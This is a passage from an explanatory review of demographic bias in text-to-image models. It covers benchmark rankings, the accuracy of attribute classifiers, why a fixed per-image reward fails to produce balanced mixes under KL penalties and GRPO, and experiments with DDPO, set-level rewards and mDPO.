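| BLIP3-o | 0.403 | 0.186 | 0.274 |

SDXL ranks as the fairest of the eight generators on neutral prompts, which ask only for "a person", but second to last once the prompts include the nine words. Its gender entropy on neutral prompts is 0.997, which is almost an even split. For "successful" it is 0.469, which corresponds to nine people of one gender for every one of the other, and the entropy for race falls from 0.84 to 0.20. For "professional", gender stays nearly balanced at 0.94, but the entropies for age and race are only 0.27 and 0.36. Entropy doesn't show which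 group dominates, so identifying the stereotype requires each group's share of the images.

The ranking depends heavily on a few words. With only nine scores, the 10th percentile lies between the two lowest, so SDXL's 0.287 is calculated entirely from its scores for "successful" and "aggressive". The paper also tests other percentiles, but its 5th percentile is higher than its 10th for four of the eight models, which is impossible. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, though SDXL's drop is far too large to dismiss.

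The benchmark also contains no occupations. FLUX.1-dev scores well above Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on it, with an MGBI of 0.678 against 0.521. Onoda and colleagues measured racial balance on occupation prompts and found the reverse, with Fairness Scores of 0.39 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both results can hold because they cover different prompts and attributes, but neither model is fairer on both measures.

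### How accurate are the classifiers?

All these scores depend on a classifier's labels. Chen and colleagues trained their own classifier, SpaFreq, which processes each image both as an ordinary picture and after a wavelet transform that brings out edges and fine texture. On 518 generated images with human-checked labels, SpaFreq labeled gender correctly in 97.9% of cases, age in 95.4% and race in 92.3%. It labeled all three correctly in 89.7% of cases, compared with 77.8% for FairFace, a widely used classifier trained on real photographs.

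SpaFreq had an advantage in this test. The 518 images came from the eight generators that the benchmark evaluates, and the training data included about 20,000 images from eight generators. Training on generated images seems to help. When Chen and colleagues trained SpaFreq only on the photographs from FairFace's dataset, its accuracy for race on the generated images fell to 84.8%.

Onoda and colleagues use CLIP as a classifier, both for the reward and as one of three evaluators. CLIP compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a Latino person" and picks the group whose phrase matches best. On 2,500 labelled photographs, 500 from each racial group, its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across the groups) was 0.767, compared with 0.805 for FairFace. CLIP was least accurate on white faces, labelling only 258 of the 500 as white and 212 as Latino.

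Errors like this can make a model look much fairer than it is. Suppose a generator draws only white people and CLIP makes the same mistakes on its images. The measured shares would be about 52% white, 42% Latino and 6% split among the other three groups. The measured Fairness Score would be about 0.33, when the true score is 0. This is a serious distortion, given that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.42 for race under CLIP. The same model scores 0.49 under FairFace and 0.29 under the third evaluator, a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the person's appearance.

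Much smaller error rates matter as well. If a classifier correctly labels a share $\alpha_0$ of the women and a share $\alpha_1$ of the men, a model whose true share of women is $p$ will appear to have

$$\hat p = p\,\alpha_0 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_1)$$

Teo and colleagues tested this on their hand-labelled Stable Diffusion faces. CLIP's accuracy was 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men, yet its labels for the prompt "an individual" gave a share of women of 20.3% instead of 18.6%. Men made up four-fifths of the images, so far more men than women were mislabelled. An error of 1.7 points hardly matters when the skew is this large, but it does matter when measuring small improvements. Teo and colleagues point to earlier debiasing papers whose reported gains were smaller than the measurement errors Teo's team found in comparable tests. Their correction method, CLEAM, solves the equation for $p$, which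 gave 18.7% here. It requires the classifier's error rates to be known and to stay the same on the model under test.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is safer than comparing it with an outside standard. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of emotions in generated faces, found that FairFace recognised only 70–80% of the white faces as white, but that this rate was fairly stable across emotions. A stable error largely cancels out when two sets of images are compared. The comparison is less reliable when the classifier also supplies the reward, because the generator may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Onoda and colleagues therefore also report scores from two evaluators that were not used in training.

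### Ambiguous faces

Those three evaluators often disagree. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images, Onoda and colleagues found that each pair's agreement on race had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement concerned images that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. Across the original and the fine-tuned model, all three evaluators agreed on only 14–26% of these images, compared with 53–80% of those FairFace labelled white, Black or Asian.

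In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) got far better results with explicit prompts, which name the group to show. They generated 1,832 faces with prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and used the race and gender named in the prompt as the correct labels. FairFace and CLIP classified race correctly for 95–96% of the faces and gender for more than 99%. A third classifier, DeepFace, was correct for 88% on race and 93% on gender. Agreement between each pair of classifiers, measured by kappa, was at least 0.85.

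The two studies are compatible, because the second test was easier. It used only four racial groups and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom classifiers often confuse with others. A generator may also draw a more typical face when the prompt names a group. A bias score has to count images from neutral prompts, which can produce faces that fit several groups. High accuracy on prompts that name a group is therefore weak evidence that a classifier works on neutral ones.

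Ambiguous faces may have no correct label, and a better classifier can't remove this kind of uncertainty. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two people independently labelled 600 generated images without seeing the classifiers' answers. They disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either of them disagreed with the best automatic labeller.

### What the categories leave out

People define their own race and gender, but a generated person can't. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that measurements on generated images can therefore only concern perceived identity, the group someone appears to belong to. The study compares each generated image with photographs of real people who stated their own race and gender, and finds the group it most resembles. This avoids an explicit race or gender classifier, but the result is still a judgement about appearance. The study also considered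 skin tone as a substitute but found it had limitations too.

The list of racial groups differs between studies. Onoda and colleagues count white, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino people, where "Asian" means East or Southeast Asian and "Indian" means South Asian. Indigenous and multiracial people have no category. The team drops FairFace's Middle Eastern category and rescales the probabilities of the others, so a face that looks Middle Eastern counts towards another group. Chen and colleagues merge Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others", because annotators agreed least about these two groups. A model could therefore replace all Latino people with Middle Eastern people without changing its score.

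The list of racial groups also determines what counts as balance. FairFace's original list has seven, and a generator that drew all seven equally often would be perfectly fair by that list. HoloFair merges two pairs of these groups, leaving five, and by its list the same generator would have a Fairness Score of only 0.79.

The classifiers in these studies label every face "male" or "female", so non-binary people can't appear in the results. A model that drew equal numbers of very masculine men and very feminine women, and nobody in between, would get a perfect score.

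## Why is a balanced mix hard to reward one image at a time?

Balance is a property of a set of images, so it can't be measured from a single portrait of a judge the way sharpness, attractiveness or fidelity to the prompt can. The policy-gradient methods described above normally score each image separately. The obvious way to use them for fairness is to add a fixed bonus to the reward for images of underrepresented groups. This can work in theory, but only if the bonus is exactly the right size, which differs between prompts and changes with the training settings. The alternative is to score several images together, but then it is hard to tell how much each image contributed to the score.

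### A fixed bonus favours a single group

Suppose every image of group $k$ earns a fixed reward $r_k$, and the model shows that group in a share $p_k$ of its images. The average reward is

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, r_k$$

The average reward is linear in each group's share of the images. Moving one image in a hundred from a lower-reward group to a higher-reward one always raises the average by the same amount, however common the higher-reward group already is. The average is therefore highest when the model shows only the group with the highest reward. If all groups get the same reward, every mix has the same average, so the reward does not favor a balanced mix.

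Onoda and colleagues tried this on a toy model that picks one of nine clusters of points. When they rewarded one cluster, the model concentrated on it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the general point that training a language model only to maximise a reward inevitably collapses its range of outputs.

Rewarding images of men and women equally can also make an existing skew worse during training. Suppose a model draws men in 60% of its images, women in 30% and a botched face in 10%. Images of men and women get a reward of 1, and botched faces get 0. The average reward is 0.9, so images of men and women both have an advantage of 0.1. But the model draws men twice as often, so their images contribute twice as much to each update, and the ratio of men to women grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in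 Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this feedback loop for a simplified model that chooses directly between outcomes.

### The KL penalty turns a bonus into a multiplier

A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ changes the optimum. If $q_k$ is the share of group $k$ in the original model's images, training now maximises

$$\sum_k p_k\, r_k - \beta \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

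Setting the derivative with respect to each share to zero, while keeping the sum of the shares at one, gives

$$p_k \propto q_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof for individual outputs. The proof also holds for groups because every image in a group gets the same multiplier.

If all rewards are equal, the multipliers cancel and the original mix remains, whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty therefore stops the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, although they write that such measures only delay the collapse. For the same reason, a reward that treats all groups alike leaves the inherited skew in place.

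Equal shares require $q_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}$ to be the same for every group, so the rewards must be

$$r_k = -\beta \log q_k + \text{constant}$$

With a 90/10 split and $\beta = 0.05$, the rarer group needs an extra reward of $0.05 \times \log 9$, or about 0.11, to reach a 50/50 mix. This reward makes its images nine times as likely relative to the others. If an engineer then halves $\beta$ and keeps the reward the same, the multiplier is squared to 81 and the split becomes 10/90.

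| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Multiplier from a bonus of 0.11 | Final share of the rarer group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.025 | 81 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 59,049 | over 99.9% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, observed such a flip in a simulation. One kind of output had a reward of 0.75, and another, originally about seven times rarer, had a reward of 1. The formula predicted a tipping point at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the trained model's preference switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. They also point out that the multipliers become extreme at the weak penalties common in language-model training. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward of two initially equally likely outputs $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. *Beyond the Dirac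 Delta* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image generators, where the optimum shrinks to the single image with the highest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero.

All this describes training that runs until it reaches the optimum. A run that stops early ends up somewhere between the original mix and the optimum, so a bonus that is too large can still produce equal shares for one prompt at some point in training, but that point differs between prompts.

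### Every prompt needs its own bonus

The right bonus depends on the original share, which varies from prompt to prompt. These figures are for $\beta = 0.05$:

| Original share of women | Bonus that women's images need | Final share with a bonus of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.04 | 79% |
| 50% | 0 | 90% |
| 90% | −0.11 | 99% |

A bonus that balances the engineers would make almost all the nurses women. To avoid this, a developer would have to measure each group's original share for every training prompt, which takes hundreds of images per prompt. The estimates are worst for the rarest groups, and if a group is missing from the sample, the formula gives it an infinite bonus.

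GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, builds the correction into the reward. It picks one good output as an anchor and gives every other good output the anchor's reward plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the anchor's original probability minus the logarithm of its own. Rarer outputs then get just enough extra reward to become as likely as the anchor. This suits language models, which can compute the probability of any text they write, but diffusion models can't do the same for a finished image. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, not groups, so a group with more distinct good images would still get a larger share.

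### GRPO ignores the size of the bonus

GRPO makes calibration harder because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a group of ten images shows nine men and one woman, and the woman's image gets the bonus of 0.11. The mean is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the advantages are 3 for the woman and −0.33 for each man. A bonus of 0.001 or 100 would give the same advantages.

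When a group contains five men and five women, training should stop shifting the mix. GRPO still pushes towards women, because it gives each image of a woman an advantage of 1 and each image of a man an advantage of −1. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages would be 0.055 and −0.055, and the KL penalty would exactly offset them, so the division makes the push about 18 times too strong.

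Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculate the final mix that such training produces. With two possible outputs and large sampling groups, the mix depends on $\beta$, the original shares and which output earns the higher reward, but not on how much higher that reward is. For the 90/10 example with $\beta = 0.05$, their formula gives the rarer group 99.8% of the images. This result assumes GRPO's original penalty, which behaves like a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. With the ordinary KL penalty, the rarer group gets 100%. If training uses the ordinary penalty and subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the exponential formula applies again.

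In practice, rewards often also include a term for image quality. The standard deviation then reflects differences in quality as well, so the effective size of the bonus varies between groups of images. Methods that give GRPO a calibrated reward seem to have the same problem. In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, a language model's reward is the logarithm of an answer's target probability, which GRPO then standardises within the group.

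### Scoring several images together

A reward computed over a set of images avoids the calibration problem by measuring balance directly. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* that a goal for a population of images generally can't be expressed as a reward for a single image. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion earlier, so they compute their parity reward over 16 images at once.

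Small batches exaggerate the imbalance, as shown above, but this doesn't move the optimum. The formula for the expected squared parity distance in a batch of $n$ images can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) D^2 + \tfrac{1}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

The last term is the same for every model, so with two or more images, the expected value is lowest when the true distance $D$ is zero, which happens when the shares are equal. With one image, $D$ drops out of the formula and every mix scores the same, as with equal fixed rewards.

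A reward can favor balance with sets of only two images. With two groups, the squared distance from an even split is 0 if the images show different groups and 0.5 if they show the same one. A model with a 90/10 split draws a matching pair 82% of the time and averages 0.41, while a balanced model draws one 50% of the time and averages 0.25. Onoda and colleagues prove a similar result for a reward that counts how many groups appear in a set. That reward is constant for sets of one image, but for any larger set its expected value is highest only when the groups have equal shares.

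A set-level reward is also much less sensitive to the penalty weight. Suppose training minimises the squared parity distance plus the KL penalty, starts from the 90/10 split and uses large batches. The rarer group ends at 45% for $\beta = 0.1$, 47% for 0.05 and 49% for 0.025, compared with 25%, 50% and 90% under the fixed bonus. The set-level reward falls slightly short of parity because the penalty pulls the model back towards its original mix, but it doesn't overshoot, since its push towards parity weakens as the shares even out. The developer doesn't need to know the original shares, and the same reward works for engineers and nurses.

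When the target mix is unequal, rewarding batches for being close to it favors a model that is more lopsided than the target. If the target is 80/20 and each batch has four images, the expected squared distance between the batch's mix and the target is lowest when the model's own mix is 90/10, because a more lopsided model has less random variation. With 16 images, it is lowest at 82/18. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, remove this error by estimating the random variation from the batch and subtracting it.

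### One score for sixteen images

When all 16 images in a batch share one score, a single image of a woman gets the same low score as the 15 images of men. Training still moves toward balance on average, because batches that happen to include more women score higher, but the signal is weak. In batches of 16 from a model with a 90/10 split, the group an image shows explains only about 6% of the variation in its score, and the other 15 images explain the rest. Larger batches measure the balance better but further reduce each image's effect on the score.

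A shared score also doesn't suit GRPO, because every advantage is zero when all the images for a prompt have the same reward. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by normalising over the whole training batch, but the advantage then partly reflects how skewed the model's images for each prompt were to begin with. A set of images of engineers can therefore get a negative advantage even if it is more balanced than the sets the model usually produces for that prompt.

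Newer fairness methods give each image its own credit, for instance by counting how common its demographic group is or by measuring what the set would lose without it. Sinha and colleagues use a simple version for other tasks, dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the set. If a set shows nine men and one woman and every image would otherwise get a reward of 1, each man's image gets about 1.1 and the woman's gets 10. Training then settles where shares are proportional to the original rewards, so equal original rewards lead to equal shares. GRPO's rescaling does less harm here because the gap between the adjusted rewards disappears once the mix is balanced.

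In a test on a grid with several equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the modified version covered them all and reduced the distance from the target mix by about 90%. On a four-dimensional grid, the reduction was only about 30%. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) pursues the same goal for outcomes on a continuous scale, where there are no separate groups to count.

If the attribute classifier is differentiable, its gradient can also be used to assign credit to each image. Luan and colleagues use this to steer a batch of images during sampling, without retraining the model. Each image is denoised separately, and the images affect one another only through a final loss that compares the batch's mix with the target. The gradient of that loss indicates how each image should change.

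### Requiring a mix from language models

Researchers proposed training language models to produce a required mix before diffusion models became popular. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) distinguish requirements for every text, such as being about sports, from requirements for the whole collection, such as mentioning a woman in half of the texts. They argue that rewards for individual texts can't enforce a requirement on the collection.

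Among all distributions that meet the requirements, they look for the one closest to the original model in KL distance. This generalises the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes published in 1957. If $a(x)$ is the original probability of a text and $\phi(x)$ is 1 when it mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, the solution is

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\, e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

This is the KL-penalty formula with $\lambda$ in place of $r/\beta$. To find $\lambda$, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the original model and adjust $\lambda$ until the reweighted sample has the required mix. They then train the model to imitate the resulting distribution. Imitation matters because using the same formula as an ordinary reward, without a KL penalty, can make the model repeat a single output. In a test that required very positive text, a model trained that way wrote the same text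 in all 10,000 samples.

Their main bias test used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. With a target of 50%, training raised that share to about 36%. They also set targets for four professional fields at once. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, both with a target of 40%, while business and sports came close to their targets of 10%. The formula describes a distribution that meets every target exactly, but the trained model only approximated it.

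### Calibrating a model to a target mix

Smith and colleagues extend this approach to several kinds of generator, including diffusion models, and compare a per-image reward with a set-level one. The per-image method, CGM-reward, estimates the correct reward for each image from samples of the original model and then trains with it. The set-level method, CGM-relax, minimises the squared distance between each group's share of a batch and its target share. Both methods add a KL penalty. The gradient of the squared distance solves much of the credit problem because it splits into a separate signal for each image. If a batch is 90% men and the target is 50%, each image of a man gets a signal of about −0.8 and each image of a woman gets about +0.8, and both signals shrink to zero as the batch approaches balance.

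In a simulation with a simple diffusion model, CGM-relax and CGM-reward could both raise a cluster's share to 80%, whether it started at 50% or only 0.1%. CGM-relax also removed most of the error when the model had to meet up to 1,000 targets at once. With more than 30 targets, CGM-reward usually couldn't find a reward that fitted its samples, and it did worse than CGM-relax even when Smith and colleagues supplied the exact reward.

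The image tests of CGM-relax and CGM-reward covered only animals. The generator was a normalising flow, which turns noise into a picture through an invertible function. About 36% of its wildlife pictures showed lions, and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. The target was equal shares of six animals. To reach it, 31% of the original pictures would have had to show a different animal, and CGM-relax cut that figure to 10%. About 8% of the new pictures showed animals from outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals. CGM-reward barely changed the model and didn't reduce the imbalance, so a per-image reward that is correct in theory can still fail in practice.

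Smith and colleagues also trained a language model to balance the gender of characters in children's stories. Only 18% of its stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer. They trained a single LoRA adapter on many professions, with a separate balance target for each. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa's method, though it moved the model further from the original. Of the six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

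## What did the first experiments find?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that a reward can even out the mix of people in images generated from a single prompt, sometimes almost completely. Correcting one model for many prompts was much harder. In the largest experiment, at Pinterest, training with a fairness reward reduced the skew in skin tone by less than a fifth, and training with a preference reward increased it by about as much.

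### Whiskey and roses

One of the first tests of bias reduction with a policy gradient concerned a brand name rather than people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. In the DPOK paper, Fan and colleagues trained the model on this one prompt. Their reward was ImageReward, which predicts human preference and gives whiskey pictures a low score for this prompt. After training, the model drew flowers, and the score had risen from −0.52 to 1.12.

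This corrected a wrong association between a phrase and a thing. Most people who type "four roses" want flowers, so each picture is right or wrong by itself, and the best model draws flowers every time. A reward for single images suits this task but not the correction of a demographic skew. A male judge and a female judge are both correct responses to "a portrait of a judge", and the problem is how often each appears.

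The test also covered only one prompt, chosen because the model did badly on it. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 104 or 183 prompts at once, the average score rose by only 0.33 or 0.45, compared with 1.64 for "Four roses". They reported that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning.

### Balancing one prompt

*Diminishing Stereotype Bias in Image Generation Model using Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, by Chen and Foussereau, used DDPO to try to correct a demographic skew. They did the project for a Berkeley course taught by Sergey Levine, one of DDPO's inventors. Their first reward was the probability, according to a gender classifier, that an image showed the underrepresented gender. Before training, Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "photo of the face of an electrical engineer". After eight training steps, every image showed a woman. The mix shifted by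 almost 12 points in a single step, too fast to stop training at an even split. In theory, a fixed bonus for one group should overshoot like this.

Their second reward depends on the whole batch. If $q$ is the share of women, every image of the rarer gender gets $|q-\tfrac12|$ and every image of the other gender gets $-|q-\tfrac12|$. The average over the batch is

$$\bar r = -2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

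which is the squared parity distance for two groups with a minus sign. It is highest at an even split, and the bonus switches to men as soon as women are in the majority. For "photo of the face of a mechanical engineer", the average reward started below −0.25, which corresponds to fewer than 15% women. It came close to zero within 12 steps, and 8 of 16 images generated afterwards showed women. With "computer scientist", the reward dropped sharply at step 20 but recovered and settled near balance.

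Sixteen images are too few to confirm an even split, since 8 out of 16 is compatible with a true share of about 25% to 75%. The classifier correctly labelled all 16 mechanical engineers in one check, but only 81% of a larger sample of generated people. Chen and Foussereau also had the impression that faces became more gender-neutral during training. If the classifier labels half of a batch of ambiguous faces male and half female, the batch gets the same reward as one with eight men and eight women, so the reward could rise without the intended change.

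Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, based the reward on reference photographs instead of a classifier. For each attribute, they collected 25 photographs with it and 25 without, such as faces with and without glasses. CLIP converts the photographs and a set of generated images into lists of numbers, and the reward rises as the generated set comes to cover the same range as the photographs. They rewarded each image by how much the set's reward would fall without it.

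In the first experiments, researchers trained Stable Diffusion on the prompt "a headshot of a person", then used CLIP to label 200 new images. The table shows the results as the KL divergence from an even split, along with the split each value implies.

| Attribute | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 (89:11) | 0.0002 (51:49) |
| Skin tone | 0.308 (87:13) | 0.0005 (52:48) |
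| Age | 0.578 (98:2) | 0.000002 (50:50) |

These figures are for the better of two versions of the reward. The exact values after training mean little, because 200 images from a perfectly balanced generator would have an average divergence of about 0.0025 by chance. CLIP supplied both the reward and the labels, so any mistakes it made during training could recur in the test. Still, errors of a few points could not hide a skew as large as the original.

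None of these experiments shows whether the correction carries over to other prompts. Even rewording a prompt could affect it, since Gupta and Brown found that the gender mix varies substantially with phrasing, and that newer generations of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to phrasing than older ones.

### A policy gradient that failed

In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, He, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to make the problem easier by training only two numbers for gender and six for skin type. They left Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and, during sampling, steered each image away from a blend of text descriptions of the groups. The trained numbers set how much of each description went into the blend. The approach extends Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers images away from inappropriate content.

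The policy gradient method treated the generator as a black box. In each round, it drew several random settings of the numbers, generated 100 images with each and used CLIP to label the faces. The reward for a setting was $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the KL divergence of the measured shares from equal shares. The method then moved towards the settings with higher rewards.

He and colleagues tried 5 to 60 settings per round and 3 to 50 rounds, but the mix stayed about as skewed as before. Longer runs were impractical. One setting took about 5.4 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, so 50 rounds with 60 settings would take more than 11 days. They therefore ran a simulation in which a small neural network stood in for the image generator. Even there, the policy gradient needed more than 50,000 rounds to converge, and the divergence only fell from about 0.24 to 0.16.

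They preferred a simpler rule, which they call iterative distribution alignment. If group $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the images and there are $K$ groups, its number $a_k$ changes by

$$a_k \leftarrow a_k + \alpha\left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The more common a group is, the more strongly the sampler steers away from it. For prompts about "a person", men made up 74% of the original images. The first update, which uses a step size of 1, sets the number for men to 0.24 and the number for women to −0.24. That alone changed the mix to 48% men, and a second round brought it to 49%. The rule also worked for occupations, though less completely where the original images were nearly all male:

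| Occupation | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 64% |
| Professor | 100% | 57% |
| Politician | 90% | 65% |
| Cashier | 33% | 49% |
| Teacher | 20% | 45% |
| Housekeeper | 2% | 46% |

The two methods use the same labels, but the rule gets far more information from them. The policy gradient reduces 100 labels to a single number, which doesn't indicate which group is too common, so it has to find the right direction by trial and error. The rule uses each group's share directly. It assumes that steering away from a group makes that group rarer, which He and colleagues admit they can't prove.

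This failure is weak evidence against policy gradients in general. DDPO learns from the denoising steps of every image, and Chen and Foussereau's version of it came close to balance in 12 steps. The alignment rule cut the divergence for six skin types from 0.238 to 0.003, but even a perfectly balanced generator would get that close in only about 1% of batches of 100 images. The before-and-after pictures have the same layout, which suggests that every round started from the same noise. The rule may therefore have balanced that particular batch better than it would balance new images. The search also has to start again for every new prompt, which takes 5 to 20 minutes each time.

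### Pinterest trains on many prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a single fine-tuned model could be fairer on prompts it had not seen in training. They started with 240 million Pinterest images of people and had BLIP, a captioning model, describe each one. They removed captions with terms for race or ethnicity, such as "African" or "Asian". Without this filter, the reward would also penalise the model for drawing only Asian people when the prompt asked for them. The fairness training used the remaining captions as prompts and did not use the photographs.

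Each training step used 16 images for each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 images. A classifier sorted the people in them into four classes of skin tone, from dark to light, and the 16 images for each prompt shared one reward, their negative parity distance. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on 128 A100 processors and updated the model at only 5 of the 50 denoising steps in each round.

They tested the model on two sets of prompts that differed from the training captions. Each prompt in the first set was "a portrait of" followed by one of 100 occupations. The second set had 200 prompts describing people with random objects, taken from HRS-Bench, a benchmark for image generators. The parity distance is hard to picture, so the table also gives the share the largest class would have if the other three were equally common, which is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}D$ for a distance of $D$.

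| Model | Distance, occupations | Largest class | Distance, HRS-Bench | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.575 | 75% | 0.578 | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.556 | 73% | 0.576 | 75% |
| RAFT | 0.464 | 65% | 0.527 | 71% |
| Reward-weighted | 0.562 | 74% | 0.527 | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.453 | 64% | 0.498 | 68% |

The three fine-tuned models all started from Stable Diffusion 2. On occupations, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced the largest skin-tone class from about 73% to 64% of the images, when equal shares would be 25%. This is a more modest change than their claim that the model "greatly reduces the skintone bias" suggests. If the test used 16 images per prompt, as the training did, correcting for chance only changes the two shares to about 71% and 61%. They report a larger improvement for occupations with strong stereotypes, such as dentists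 and judges.

The distance also doesn't show which skin tones became more common. A model that split its images evenly between the two lightest classes and never drew anyone darker would have a distance of 0.5, close to the 0.498 on HRS-Bench. The result for occupations is more informative, because a model that drew only two classes could not average 0.453.

RAFT, which trains on the model's best samples, came within about one point of the policy gradient on occupations. But its portraits, such as those of police officers, were oversaturated and less realistic. Reward weighting didn't help on occupations. It takes all its samples from the original model, which hardly ever produces a balanced set. With one class at 73% and the others at 9% each, a set of 16 has exactly four images in each class about once in 200,000 tries.

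Two factors may have limited what the policy gradient achieved. Sharing one score among 16 images gives each image only a weak signal. Onoda and colleagues later addressed this by crediting different images for different groups. The training also included some of the original pretraining loss, computed on 12 million images from LAION-5B. This loss kept the pictures realistic rather than grainy, but it also trained the model on web images, which could have pulled the mix back towards the original skew. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much either factor contributed.

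The numbers were modest, but the result was important because the model improved on 300 test prompts without separate training for them. When Zhang and colleagues published the study at the ECCV conference later in 2024, they described the goal in the abstract as "social diversity" instead of "fairness". The new term fits the reward better, since the reward only measures variation in skin tone.

### One reward can undo another

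Zhang and colleagues also trained separate models with two other rewards. One was ImageReward. The other, for composition, was an object detector's average confidence that the image contained the objects in the prompt, such as "an apple next to an avocado". They then measured all the models on all three goals, averaging over several test sets:

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | Object detection | Parity distance | Largest skin-tone class |
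|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 | 74% |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 | 82% |
| Composition | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 | 75% |
| Skin tone | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 | 66% |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 | 68% |

Training on ImageReward alone raised the parity distance by 0.092, while the skin-tone reward lowered it by 0.088. A developer who trains a model only to please users could therefore unintentionally make its skew noticeably worse. Later audits of ImageReward examined the causes.

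The skin-tone reward had side effects too, lowering the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093 and making the model slightly worse at drawing the requested objects. Zhang and colleagues compare both effects to the "alignment tax" in language models, where training for one goal makes a model worse at others. They explain that a reward for one aspect of an image doesn't keep the model from getting worse at the rest. Some of the drop in score may also come from bias in ImageReward. If it gives higher scores to images of people with light skin, a more balanced set gets a lower score even when the pictures are just as good.

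Training on all three rewards avoided most of these losses. In every round, the team drew separate prompts for each goal, scored the images with the matching reward and took one gradient step per goal. Because each image received only one reward, the rewards could conflict only in their updates to the shared weights. The resulting model scored better than the original on all three measures, and its portraits of occupations looked better than those from the model trained on the skin-tone reward alone.

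According to the paper, joint training achieved over 80% of the specialised models' performance on every measure. This compares final scores, so it includes what Stable Diffusion 2 could already do. Counting only improvement over the original model, joint training achieved 84% of the specialised model's gain on ImageReward, 77% on parity distance and 66% on object detection. Preference and balance can thus improve together, at least from this starting point, but the largest skin-tone class still made up about 68% of the images.

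### Learning from balanced and unbalanced sets

Later in 2024, Wang, Zhao and colleagues extended DPO in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. Their method, mDPO, learns from pairs of a better and a worse set of images, where DPO uses pairs of single images. For each of 40 occupations, the better set had six images, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The worse set came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. mDPO raises the average probability of the images in the better set relative to those in the worse one, using the original model as the reference point.

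They tested it on ten other occupations with the Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen images show different groups. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.667 for three races.

| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO with single images | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO with sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If every occupation had the same gender split, these scores would correspond to splits of 94:6 for the original model, 83:17 with single-image DPO, 80:20 with ordinary fine-tuning and 77:23 with mDPO.

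mDPO, which compares sets of images, worked best, but most of the gain came from the training images. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 86% of mDPO's improvement for gender and 84% for race. Single-image DPO also improved the balance considerably, because its preferred images came from sets that Wang and colleagues had already balanced.

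## How do newer methods credit each image for its part in a balanced set?

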